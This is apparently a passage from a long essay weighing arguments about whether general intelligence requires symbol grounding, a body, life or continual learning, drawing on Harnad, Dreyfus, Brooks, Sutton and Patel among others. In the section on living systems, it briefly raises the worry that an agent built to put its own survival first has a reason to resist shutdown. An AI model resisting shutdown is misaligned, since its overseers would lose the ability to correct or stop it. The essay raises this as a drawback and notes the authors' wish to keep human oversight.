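In Harnad's solution, a system first needs two kinds of representation drawn from its senses. Iconic representations are copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sensors, and the system can compare them to judge how alike two horses look. Categorical representations keep only the features that distinguish horses from other things. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from feedback on the names it gives objects. Once the system can reliably name horses and stripes, it can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and recognise the first zebra it sees. The new word is connected to the world through the old ones, so only a basic vocabulary requires direct sensory contact.

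The behavioural test of grounding is whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols stand for. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad distinguishes two versions of Turing's test. T2 covers only verbal ability, while T3 also covers the ability to perceive and handle what the words are about, as a robot might. A system that only exchanges text can at best pass T2. If Harnad is right, grounding is part of what it means to think with symbols, but it requires only sensors and enough movement to sort objects, and the system need not be alive.

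Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the problem to language models. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is something a speaker might intend to communicate with it, and understanding as getting from e to i. A model trained only to predict text is given expressions without the intentions behind them, so it has no data from which to learn the pairing. More text cannot help, because it only adds expressions.

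Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, each with one stranded English speaker. The octopus has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how one speaker, B, will reply to the other, A. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can only offer vague praise, because it does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing useful to say. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

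Language models have become much better at practical requests since then, but today's models are a poor test of the argument, which covers only systems trained solely to predict text. Developers now also train models on images, the results of running code, and people's judgments. Bender and Koller accept that such data could teach some meaning. For instance, they concede that a model could learn what Java programs do if its training data included tests that pair inputs with outputs and its developers enabled it to recognise and interpret those tests. Their argument therefore supports a need for some information besides text, which captioned photographs might provide, but not a need for a body.

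Another reply is that words can refer to things without any help from the speaker's senses. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely says that Peano, rather than Gödel, proved arithmetic incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, the pattern would refer to nobody. Luke's word refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Similarly, people who cannot tell elms from beeches still refer to elms when they say "elm", partly because they defer to those who can.

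The text that a language model learns from has the same kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a lack of contact with Peano, or with apples, does not stop a model's words from referring to them. They argue that reference depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community, which they leave open. They suggest that membership may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that Hilary Putnam, who helped originate this theory of reference, also required such intentions. It adds that inheriting a causal link to human language may not be enough unless training has also given the model's internal states the function of tracking things in the world.

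Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models meet that condition, particularly those trained further on human feedback. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still talk about it, because they learned the term from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as another link in this chain of testimony. They also argue that senses would not guarantee reference. A model trained to predict complete recordings of what people see, hear, feel and do would have rich connections between words, sights and movements, but it would still be predicting records of other people's dealings with the world, as a text model does. They conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for words to refer.

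Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, think that this inheritance lets models avoid the grounding problem without solving it. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects and the mappings between them, to compare how people and models arrive at claims about the world. An answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here h is a person's situation, including what they know and want to find out. P_AI(h) is the set of claims a reader would take from the model's answer, and P_human(h) is the set an idealised person could draw from reliable human writing. Floridi and colleagues count any claim in the first set but not the second as a hallucination, such as the refund policy for bereaved travellers that Air Canada's chatbot invented. In their diagram, people also have a direct route to the world through experience. The model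 has none, so it can be right only because people have already connected the words to things.

Floridi and colleagues set a much stricter standard for grounding than Harnad does. They deny that image models or current robots are grounded, because these systems process digital representations of sensor data. This distinction is hard to defend, since the human brain also receives only nerve signals, not snow or coffee cups themselves. They reply that human perception is experiential and takes place among people who hold each other responsible for what they say. But then what the systems lack is something like consciousness and social standing, which a body does not automatically supply. Their criterion of soundness also has an odd consequence for original work. Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem was in no human text, so it would count as a hallucination unless the idealised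 person can prove theorems that no actual person had proved.

The dispute about reference bears on intelligence only under some definitions of it. If Floridi and colleagues are right, a model's proof means something only to its readers, but it is still a proof, and an engineer can use it. Their view would therefore not affect a definition of general intelligence based on competence. The dispute matters a great deal if the definition requires the system itself to understand what its words are about, but there the two sides disagree mainly about what meaning is, which no performance test will settle.

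### Skill before reasoning

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI research in the 1960s, when researchers wanted programs to reason from explicit facts and rules. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), he recalls that Marvin Minsky, who ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expected a few million facts about objects to give a program common sense. Dreyfus thought the real difficulty was knowing which facts matter at a given moment. When someone moves a chair, the cushion on it moves too, but the walls stay the same colour. The frame problem is how a program can work out which of its millions of facts to revise without checking every one.

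Minsky proposed storing descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, along with the facts that usually matter in them. But the program would first have to identify the situation as a birthday party, which would require picking out the relevant facts. It would need another stored description to choose the right description, then another to choose that one. Dreyfus took this regress as a sign that the whole approach was wrong.

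In Dreyfus's view, people avoid the regress because skilled dealing with the world, which he calls coping, comes before explicit knowledge. He took this idea from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A carpenter at work uses a hammer without first identifying it and inferring what to do with it, and would hammer worse if they stopped to observe it. Similarly, living in a city for years changes how its streets look to a person, so the way home stands out. Each success or failure refines what the person notices next time. On this account, perception already picks out what matters, and what matters depends on the perceiver's needs, interests and bodily capacities.

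Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, reached a related conclusion by building machines. Robots at the time usually read their sensors, built a model of their surroundings, made a plan and then carried it out. If something moved in the meantime, the model was out of date. Brooks instead divided the work into layers, each responsible for a behaviour. The lowest layer links distance sensors to the motors and steers the robot away from anything close. A robot with only this layer already works, though it does little else. A second layer makes the robot wander by periodically changing its heading, and a third picks a distant place and steers towards it. All the layers run at once. A higher layer can override signals in a lower one, so the robot stops wandering when it has a destination, but the lowest layer still keeps it from hitting obstacles. Brooks planned to add layers that would build maps,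 identify objects and eventually reason about them.

Instead of keeping a complete internal picture of the world, which could go out of date, these robots kept checking their sensors. Brooks liked to say that the world is its own best model. He later clarified, however, that a robot may contain "partial models of the world", as quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*.

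Brooks's *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) also argues from evolution. It took billions of years for single cells to evolve into animals that perceive and move well, while language and expert knowledge appeared only very recently and developed quickly. Brooks inferred that perception and movement are the hard part and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place.

The layered robots did not get far beyond the behaviour of insects. The most ambitious, Herbert, was meant to fetch drinks cans from around the laboratory, but there is no record of it completing the whole task without a fault. Because higher layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, a small change to a low layer could force engineers to redesign the whole controller. Dreyfus praised Brooks for abandoning internal models but thought he had sidestepped the frame problem. The robots responded to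 a few fixed features of their surroundings and did not learn, so they never had to determine what had become relevant. Brooks then moved on to a humanoid robot called Cog, which Dreyfus says achieved none of its goals. Dreyfus's brother argued that early success with simple machines did not amount to progress towards such ambitious goals.

In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni agrees with Brooks that AI researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but denies that the agents have to be robots. He points out that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that experiments in them take less money and expertise. Software agents now do a great deal of work in these environments.

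Language models support half of Dreyfus's argument. Training has shaped them to respond to what matters in a passage, rather than to choose relevant facts by following written rules. This is closer to Dreyfus's account of skill than to Minsky's plan. But they acquired this ability largely from text and without a body. Dreyfus could dismiss GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games. He complained that earlier programs succeeded only in artificial worlds where few features could matter, and ARC Prize itself calls its games closed. The mathematical results are harder to dismiss this way, because someone looking for a counterexample to an old conjecture can draw on the whole of mathematics, and nobody has marked the relevant parts beforehand.

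Those results also count against Brooks's view that perception and movement should be built before reasoning, since systems that could not cross a room have reached the forefront of mathematics. He may well be right that perception and movement are harder than reasoning, but that does not mean reasoning depends on them.

Brooks and Dreyfus defended different requirements. Brooks treated a body as a stage in building an intelligent system, and wheels with distance sensors were enough to begin with. Dreyfus thought that coping is part of intelligence itself. An encyclopedia article, *Hubert Dreyfus*, summarises his position as the claim that human-like intelligence requires bodies, and a society, more or less like ours. This claim covers only human-like intelligence. A machine with other needs might notice different things from us and be a poor judge of what matters to people, but that would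 not show it lacked general intelligence.

### Cognition as the activity of a living system

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela argued in *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980) that what makes a system alive is that it continually produces itself. They coined the word autopoiesis ("self-making") for this. A cell is the standard example. Chemical reactions inside the cell make the molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting molecules together so the reactions can continue. If the reactions stop, the membrane decays and there is no longer a cell.

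Maturana and Varela identified cognition with the way a system like this keeps itself going in its surroundings. On this view even a bacterium has a simple form of cognition. When it swims towards sugar, the sugar is food only because the bacterium needs it, and not because of anything in the sugar's chemistry alone. The philosopher Evan Thompson, in *Mind in Life* (2007), calls this sense-making and argues that human thought is an elaborate development of it.

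Varela, Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch had earlier applied related ideas to human perception in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), which called their approach enactive. They argued that perceivers do not copy a ready-made world into their heads. Colour is one of their main examples. Surfaces that reflect quite different mixtures of light can look the same to people, while animals with other kinds of receptors group the same surfaces differently. The colours an animal sees depend partly on its body and on how its ancestors lived.

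Attaching a robot body to a language model would not meet this view's requirements. A factory makes the robot's motors and cameras and technicians repair them, while the robot does nothing to produce or maintain its own parts. Someone can switch the robot off for a year and then restart it, whereas an organism that stops its activity falls apart. An engineer can program the robot to return to its charger when the battery is low, but the robot is then following the engineer's rule, and the battery reading that triggers it matters only to the engineer. Even a detailed simulation of a living cell would not make or maintain the computer it runs on.

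So the requirement is about as demanding as it can be, and it concerns what cognition is, not how it develops. It does not necessarily rule out artificial minds. Maturana and Varela described living things as a special kind of machine and saw no reason in principle why people could not build one. But building one would be synthetic biology, and giving robots better sensors would not help.

The claim that only living systems can be intelligent is just a definition unless there is something that non-living systems cannot do. The classic texts are mainly about what cognition is, so they do not list tasks that could test the claim. A definition can also decide the question in advance. Under the viability measure in *A Matter of Time*, for example, a machine with no viability would score zero even if it did everything a person can do.

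Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *A Call for Embodied AI*, come closer to a testable claim. They argue that language models cannot properly care about truth, and so cannot adjust what they know or actively look for valuable new information. They think this explains why models state falsehoods so fluently and are hard to align with human values. They recommend building agents that prioritize their own continued existence and their ties with people.

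The evidence contradicts parts of this claim. Models that work out the rules of an unfamiliar game look for valuable information and adjust to what they find. An agent can correct itself with nothing at stake, by running its own code, reading the error message and trying again. Models still make false statements, but so do people, who are alive and have good reason to care about being right. If models made these errors because they aren't alive, better training could reduce the error rate only up to a point, and the theory doesn't specify that point.

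A better test might be what a system does when nobody has given it a task. An organism always has something to do, because it has to eat and avoid harm. A machine acts on goals that people supplied, although these can be very broad and lasting. Ma and Narayanan treat survival as one more such goal, whereas defenders of the enactive view will say that a supplied goal is never the machine's own. But if a machine with supplied goals behaves in every respect like one with goals of its own, the two differ only in where their goals came from. That difference would not show up as a missing ability, though it may matter for whether the machine has a mind, and Thompson's book is as much about consciousness as about intelligence.

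Giving machines a stake in their own survival would also have a drawback, because an agent that puts its own existence first has a reason to resist shutdown. Paolo and colleagues, however, expect AI to become easier to align with human values, because people would set goals instead of editing huge amounts of data, though they still want human oversight.

### Every agreed case has a body

Neuroscientists and engineers who met at a workshop in August 2025 make a simpler argument in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026). They point out that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and that complex behaviour in octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with the more advanced behaviour of humans. They therefore hypothesise that a body is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for general intelligence. Paolo and colleagues also note that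 all known intelligence is embodied.

But the agreed cases of general intelligence have much in common besides a body. All of them are made of cells, consume food, descend from a common ancestor and eventually die. The same reasoning would show that general intelligence requires a metabolism, or DNA. These properties always occur together in animals, so singling out the body would require other cases, such as a living thing with no way to perceive or act, or a machine with a body and no metabolism.

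The observation would also be true whether or not intelligence needs a body. Until recently, only evolution had produced intelligent things, and it works on organisms, which have bodies. The chance that every agreed case of intelligence has a body is 1 if a body is necessary, and still close to 1 if a body is unnecessary but evolution produced all the cases. The observation therefore gives almost no reason to prefer either hypothesis. Before people built flying machines, a survey of everything that could fly under its own power would have found only animals that flap their wings, even though powered flight doesn't require flapping.

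The octopus slightly strengthens the case that intelligence needs a body. Its lineage separated from ours long before either had a large brain, so complex intelligence evolved at least twice, both times in animals that explore and handle objects. This suggests that an active body favours the evolution of intelligence. But evolution could not have produced a bodiless mind that learns from text, so this evidence doesn't show that such a mind is impossible.

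The argument also depends partly on the word "agreed". Language models are the obvious candidates for intelligence without a body, but they are left off the list because people disagree about them. Fellous and colleagues allow that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and suggest that a body could turn it into the "actual" kind. They do not say how an observer could tell the two apart. They also describe intelligence, in its broader sense, as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce, which excludes language models because they aren't organisms.

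Paolo and colleagues have some experimental evidence, from a 1963 study in which Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in pairs. One kitten in each pair could walk, which turned a carousel, while the other rode on the carousel and saw much the same things without controlling the movement. Only the kittens that walked developed normal vision. The passive kittens had bodies too, so the experiment shows the value of controlling one's own movement, not of simply having a body. The finding is also limited to how vision develops in one species, so it doesn't establish that no general intelligence could exist without a body.

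The hypothesis also becomes easier to accept, and less interesting, as the meaning of "body" widens. Fellous and colleagues say an embodied system can be physical, biological or simulated, as long as it senses and acts on its surroundings in a continuing loop and keeps its identity over time. They normally expect it to have a shape with physical constraints. Paolo and colleagues use a broader definition that includes an intelligent network router, because it senses traffic, learns from it and controls it. They consider social media recommendation systems, which learn from constant interaction with users, closer to embodiment than language models. They expect future personal assistants built on language models to be "embodied agents within a symbolic realm".

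If a router has a body, then a software agent that runs commands, reads the results and records what it learns in notes arguably has one too. The requirement for a body then amounts to continuing interaction with an environment, which engineers can provide without building a robot.

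## The view that intelligence is continual learning

Richard Sutton also thinks that intelligence depends on continuing interaction with an environment, but for him the interaction matters because the system learns from it. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for founding reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to reach a goal by trial and error. He regards learning as a central part of any mind, so in his view a language model whose weights stay fixed after release lacks something essential, however much knowledge it contains.

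### Learning from one's own experience

A reinforcement learning agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. It then adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. In chess the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end, so the agent has to work out which moves led to the result. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve to maximise reward. It argued that even a simple goal requires many skills in a complicated world. A squirrel that only wants food has to see, climb, remember and get past obstacles.

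In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) describe how AI systems might learn this way. They want agents to have one long stream of actions and observations, as animals do, rather than a chatbot's short, separate exchanges, and to pursue goals over months or years. A health assistant connected to someone's wearable devices could track their sleep and exercise for many months, check whether its advice was working, and change the advice if it wasn't.

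The rewards would also be different. Developers often train language models on people's judgments of answers, usually made before anyone has acted on those answers. Silver and Sutton think this limits performance, because a model cannot discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as a resting heart rate or an exam result. People can still provide grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether it was tasty, but an expert's rating of the recipe on paper would not count.

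Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also imagine systems that learned to reason by imitating people of the past. One that imitated people from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that imitated people from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world. Silver and Sutton expect a system that never does this to become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

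This is a good argument for learning from experience, but it doesn't show that the learning has to continue after release. A developer could give a system a huge amount of trial and error in training and then fix its weights. The paper's claim is also weaker than the view that present systems lack intelligence. Silver and Sutton grant that language models have become very general, and argue only that imitating people is unlikely to produce superhuman ability in many important fields. In a footnote, they count adaptation inside the context window as learning from experience. By that standard, a model with fixed weights that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game is already learning from experience, though only for a short time.

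Sutton takes a stricter view in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview from August 2026. When the host, Sonya Huang, pointed out that AI assistants store memories about their users and learn in context, he replied, "Their weights never change." A language model forms and organises many new concepts during training by changing its weights, and Sutton wants that process to continue rather than happen once. He finds it strange that anyone expects PhD-level expertise from something that no longer learns. He thinks the phrase "continual learning" should be unnecessary because all learning is continual.

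He does not object to giving a system knowledge in advance. He expects people to copy intelligent robots and let each copy continue learning from where the original left off. Khurram Javed, a former student who founded the company Oak Lab with him in 2026, accepts any amount of training before release and objects only that learning then stops. David Silver has a more radical plan for his new company, Ineffable Intelligence. According to its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, it is building a system that will have no pretraining and discover everything through its own experience.

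Sutton estimates that the skilful use of language makes up perhaps a quarter of intelligence. He thinks school is a misleading model of learning, since squirrels manage without it and no one can tell a child which muscles to move to say "Paris". Huang objected that squirrels can't prove theorems. Sutton answered that people and other animals differ only in degree, with language and culture giving people big advantages. That answer creates a problem for his case against language models. If language and culture account for much of what people can do and squirrels cannot, a system that has absorbed an enormous amount of both may have a good deal of what we value in human intelligence, even if it learned very little of it the way a squirrel learns.

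### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed's reason for thinking that learning must never stop is what they call the big world hypothesis. It can be set out in steps:

1. The world is far more complex than any agent in it. It contains many other agents, for one thing, and two equally complex agents cannot each hold a complete model of the other.
2. An agent's knowledge is therefore an approximation that leaves out most of the world.
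3. Because its capacity is limited, an agent does best with an approximation that fits the part of the world it is in, even if this approximation fits other parts badly.
4. The agent will move into other parts of the world, and the world will also change around it.
5. Any fixed approximation will therefore fit less and less well, so the agent has to keep learning.

Silver and Sutton's examples of change include a critical piece of hardware breaking down, a pandemic, and a scientific discovery that sets off a run of new technology. Javed gives the example of people who completely lose proprioception, the internal sense of how the body is positioned. At first they cannot walk at all, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by looking at their feet, replacing a sense their brains had relied on for twenty years.

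The argument applies to larger models too. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, a 2025 theoretical paper, considers an agent that is part of its environment. Such an agent is always limited relative to the environment, whatever its capacity, so the best use of its capacity is to keep adapting. The paper measures this by how well an agent can continue to change its behaviour by learning new predictions. In its experiments, standard nonlinear deep networks struggled to keep adapting in this way.

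Sutton and Javed also use the hypothesis to argue against synthetic data, which is training data that programs generate. Sutton calls relying on it "a big mistake", because any simulation is tiny compared with the world. Javed adds that someone has to decide which synthetic data is good. To train a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does, a company would first need experts who knew what the data should look like. Huang replied that several self-driving car companies have trained mainly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers compare the simulation with real roads and correct it, and that he would like the agent to do this itself. The Next Web (2026), in *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix...*, points out that developers still use a lot of synthetic data. Microsoft's Phi-4, for instance, trained on about 400 billion synthetic tokens. The objection is weakest in mathematics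 and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

The first two steps of the hypothesis are hard to deny. The last requires less than Sutton suggests, because keeping up with the world doesn't always mean changing the weights. A model that finished training in spring can read about a discovery made in autumn and use it, provided it can understand the report with the concepts it already has. Learning new concepts is harder, and Sutton and Javed think current systems fail at it. Sutton said in the interview that no AI system yet learns a model of its world and then plans with it, since in Go and formal mathematics the system is given the rules. Within weeks GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved ARC-AGI-3, where players have to discover the rules before they can plan. That result is weaker evidence against Javed's narrower claim that systems do not plan with abstractions they have discovered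 for themselves, as top athletes do when they invent private names for particular movements. It is hard to tell from a model's score on a small game whether it invented new abstractions or applied ones from its training.

The hypothesis also gives no rate at which knowledge goes out of date. Arithmetic never does, English grammar changes over generations, and a company's list of current projects may be wrong within a week. If developers retrained a model often enough for its subject, they would replace each fixed approximation before it did much harm. The programming tool Cursor already does something like this, updating the weights of its autocomplete model on a batch of data from many users. Javed agrees that this is continual learning but considers it inefficient, because a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with 100,000 others who want to teach it something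 else. Updating on one person's examples is harder because of catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls this forgetting "totally curable", partly through continual backpropagation, which keeps adding fresh random units to a network during training. However, 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, reports that Sutton conceded in a July talk that nobody can build his full design yet and that AGI may be five, ten or even twenty years away.

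Even a system that stopped learning at release would not lose its intelligence at that moment. Suppose an injury leaves a doctor with thirty years' experience unable to learn anything that lasts. The next day she can still diagnose most of her patients, including some with combinations of symptoms she has never seen. Ten years later she is prescribing drugs her colleagues have abandoned. The big world hypothesis explains this decline well, but it gives no reason to call her unintelligent the day after her injury.

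Sutton could reply that the doctor is relying on intelligence she exercised earlier, much as Chollet's formal model treats a finished program as the product of an intelligent process. Anyone may use the word that way, but then a deployed model counts as unintelligent no matter what it can do today. The hypothesis does predict that a frozen system will get worse at its work over time, and faster in fields that change quickly. This matters to anyone who relies on such a system, although a model that its developer replaces every few months has much less time to decline than the doctor had.

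### Getting better at a job

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, reached a similar conclusion from using the models. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described spending over a hundred hours on small tools that used language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post online, and help write essays. These tasks are short and involve only text, so they ought to suit a language model. Patel scored the models five out of ten. He was more bothered that they stayed at five, while his human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things about his audience and his taste.

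Patel argued that people are useful at work more because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise than because of their raw intelligence. He compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once and makes a mistake, so the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never played, reads the notes and attempts a Charlie Parker piece. Patel argued that no student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

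He did see models improve within a session. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs and showed it the results, its suggestions became good after about four paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. Summaries of the earlier conversation didn't solve the problem. Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement that had taken a lot of work because the summary had left out the reason for it.

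In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added the case of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model for this textbook problem. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because the slides depend on how one laboratory prepares them, and next week there will be another small task peculiar to that laboratory. He argued that building a training process for each task would not be worthwhile, whereas a human employee needs only some explanation and feedback.

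He also saw the companies' own behaviour as evidence, arguing that training models in advance on large numbers of specific skills makes little sense if a system that learns like a person is close (reposted in Grilo, 2026, *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*). One reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast suggested that practising enough different skills might itself teach a model how to learn. If so, models trained in more environments should pick up unfamiliar tasks faster once in use, which developers could test.

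Patel's argument is mainly about usefulness, and he says he is not talking about raw intelligence. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to separating usefulness from intelligence in a reply to the June essay, because many people consider how fast someone learns a job part of intelligence. He noted that quick thinking and learning over months tend to go together in people. AI systems are relatively worse at learning over months, so a test that predicts how well a person will learn a job may predict very little about how well a model will.

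Greenblatt also denied that people learn in a fundamentally different way from models. In his view, workers mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, much as reinforcement learning does. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but these are differences of degree, and they are shrinking. He thought that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) with some reinforcement learning would probably deal with Patel's podcast tasks, and that no company had yet made this easy to use. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a similar point in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He thinks that memory and small add-on sets of weights won't change a model radically but can teach it the kind of preferences Patel was complaining about, and that developers can retrain the whole system from time to time.

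How often developers would have to retrain the system depends partly on money and engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, imagined developers adding a round of training on recent work every week and later every day. An editor who learned only overnight would be irritating to work with because they couldn't apply the morning's corrections that afternoon, but they would still improve over a month. Weekly updates would be too slow for the macrophage slides if the laboratory needed its results before the next update.

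A model may instead need no new training because it already has the skills and lacks only the local facts. In *Continual Learning*, a 2025 blog post, Henning writes that if a system already had every skill it needed, control of a good external memory would be real progress towards human-like long-term storage. Continual learning also requires the system to refine its internal representations. Henning's example of a home robot that forgets which plants it watered last week is a failure of storage that a written list would fix, whereas Patel's saxophone example is a failure of skill, which a list can't supply. Much office work falls between these cases, since a note can easily record a client's deadlines but not an editor's sense of what will bore an audience.

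Patel himself set out a version of this reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, then disputed it. Employers often find that new employees are not worth their cost for the first six months. If a context window could hold everything from those six months, a model might learn the job without any change to its weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also argued to Patel that broad training and long contexts may be enough. The reply depends on a model using a very long context as well as a person uses experience, but accuracy still falls as contexts grow.

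Patel has since changed his forecast a great deal but his diagnosis very little. In 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. By November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He reasons that AI research, like mathematics, consists largely of well-defined problems with measurable results, so models could soon match the best human researchers and then make years of progress in a single year. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that missing learning abilities make current models less productive. He says that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor", even though it can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

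The new forecast weakens the claim that general intelligence must come from a system that learns on the job. If Patel is right, models that are poor at such learning could still invent the continual learning methods that their successors need to reach general intelligence.

### Needing too much experience

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a system that learned throughout its life but very slowly would not be generally intelligent, because general intelligence requires learning quickly from very little new data. Chollet's definition supports a similar conclusion. The essay's example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that played the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated a large collection of human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league.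 Even on the essay's generous assumption that a human professional has played for sixteen hours a day from birth to the age of 35, or about 23 years in total, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

The essay argues that more data and computing power cannot make up for this. Some skills leave few records. For example, most psychotherapy sessions go unrecorded for privacy reasons, and many business negotiations take place in private. Other skills keep changing. Some leading StarCraft players suspected that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the few hundred top players faced it repeatedly and learned to beat it. A program with fixed weights might win a best-of-five match but lose a best-of-a-hundred match spread over a month. On this view, saying that a person can play StarCraft partly means that they will adjust when an opponent tries something new.

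The last point is strong, but the figure of 2,500 is a poor measure of the gap today. AlphaStar had to learn almost everything it knew from StarCraft itself. A human beginner has already spent years learning to see, plan, read instructions and play other games. The 23-year figure was not meant to include that time, though the estimate is generous enough that it may cover some of it. A language model has also learned a great deal before it starts a new task, so the fair comparison is how much *new* experience a person and a model each need. In November 2026 Patel still listed the speed of mastering an unseen video game as a key difference between people and AI. GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than people did in ARC-AGI-3's games, which counts against this, but those games are small and turn-based, so Patel may still be right about larger ones.

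The essay's claim that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field is also out of date. The essay argued that a system unable to adapt from small amounts of data could not do research, because research is one of the most changeable occupations. Yet Patel cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Either the models adapt from less data than the essay assumed, or research requires less adaptation than it assumed.

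Human learning efficiency may also be the wrong requirement for a system that can share what it learns. Sixty thousand years of practice would be absurd for one player, but a developer only has to train a system once and can then run any number of copies. Greenblatt expects methods like this to make AI much more capable without human-level efficiency, and he thinks AI will probably automate AI research before it can learn a job from as few examples as the best people do. He estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime, while the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. If a system trained at that scale learned as much from each operation as a talented person does, it would become far more capable than any person. If that is right, learning as efficiently as a human is a much higher standard than being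 as capable as one, and a definition of general intelligence that requires such efficiency would exclude systems that could do every human job.

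## The view that the missing properties can be added

Someone can accept most criticisms of present AI systems and still think they have little bearing on when general intelligence will arrive. A new house without windows is unfit to live in, but a builder can fit windows in a few days. A house without foundations may have to come down. Some AI researchers and company leaders think the lack of a body or of lasting learning is like the missing windows. Their argument has five steps:

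1. Present AI systems lack embodiment, persistent operation, continual learning and retention, at least in part.
2. Engineers can supply each of these without discovering a new scientific principle.
3. They can do so without damaging the abilities that the systems already have.
4. If engineers can fill a gap in this way, the gap is weak evidence about how far off general intelligence is.
5. Therefore the absence of these properties is weak evidence about how far off general intelligence is.

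This argument doesn't require settling what intelligence is. If general intelligence requires a body, engineers can supply one, and if it doesn't, a system can do without. But the argument then depends entirely on forecasts about engineering, and people can easily underestimate how hard someone else's work will be. The claim that a property "can be added" therefore needs to be specific enough to check.

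### When a gap is only an engineering problem

Saying that a property can be added to an AI system should mean that four conditions hold. First, someone can describe a method that should supply the property and show a small version working. Second, the cost is tolerable for the system's users. Third, the system keeps its old abilities. Fourth, the gains grow with investment, because a method can work in a small demonstration and never get much further.

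In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) roughly grade how big an advance is needed to close each gap between GPT-5 and the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, which Khoja helped to write. The smallest grade is business-as-usual research. Next is a "standard breakthrough", such as OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, which worked through a problem at length before answering. The largest is a "paradigm shift", on the scale of the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models.

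Khoja and Hiscott expected business-as-usual research to close almost every gap. On part of one spatial reasoning test, for example, OpenAI's models improved from 43.8% to 70.8% in fifteen months, while people averaged 88.9%. The exception was long-term memory storage, which they equate with continual learning and thought required a standard breakthrough, though probably not a paradigm shift.

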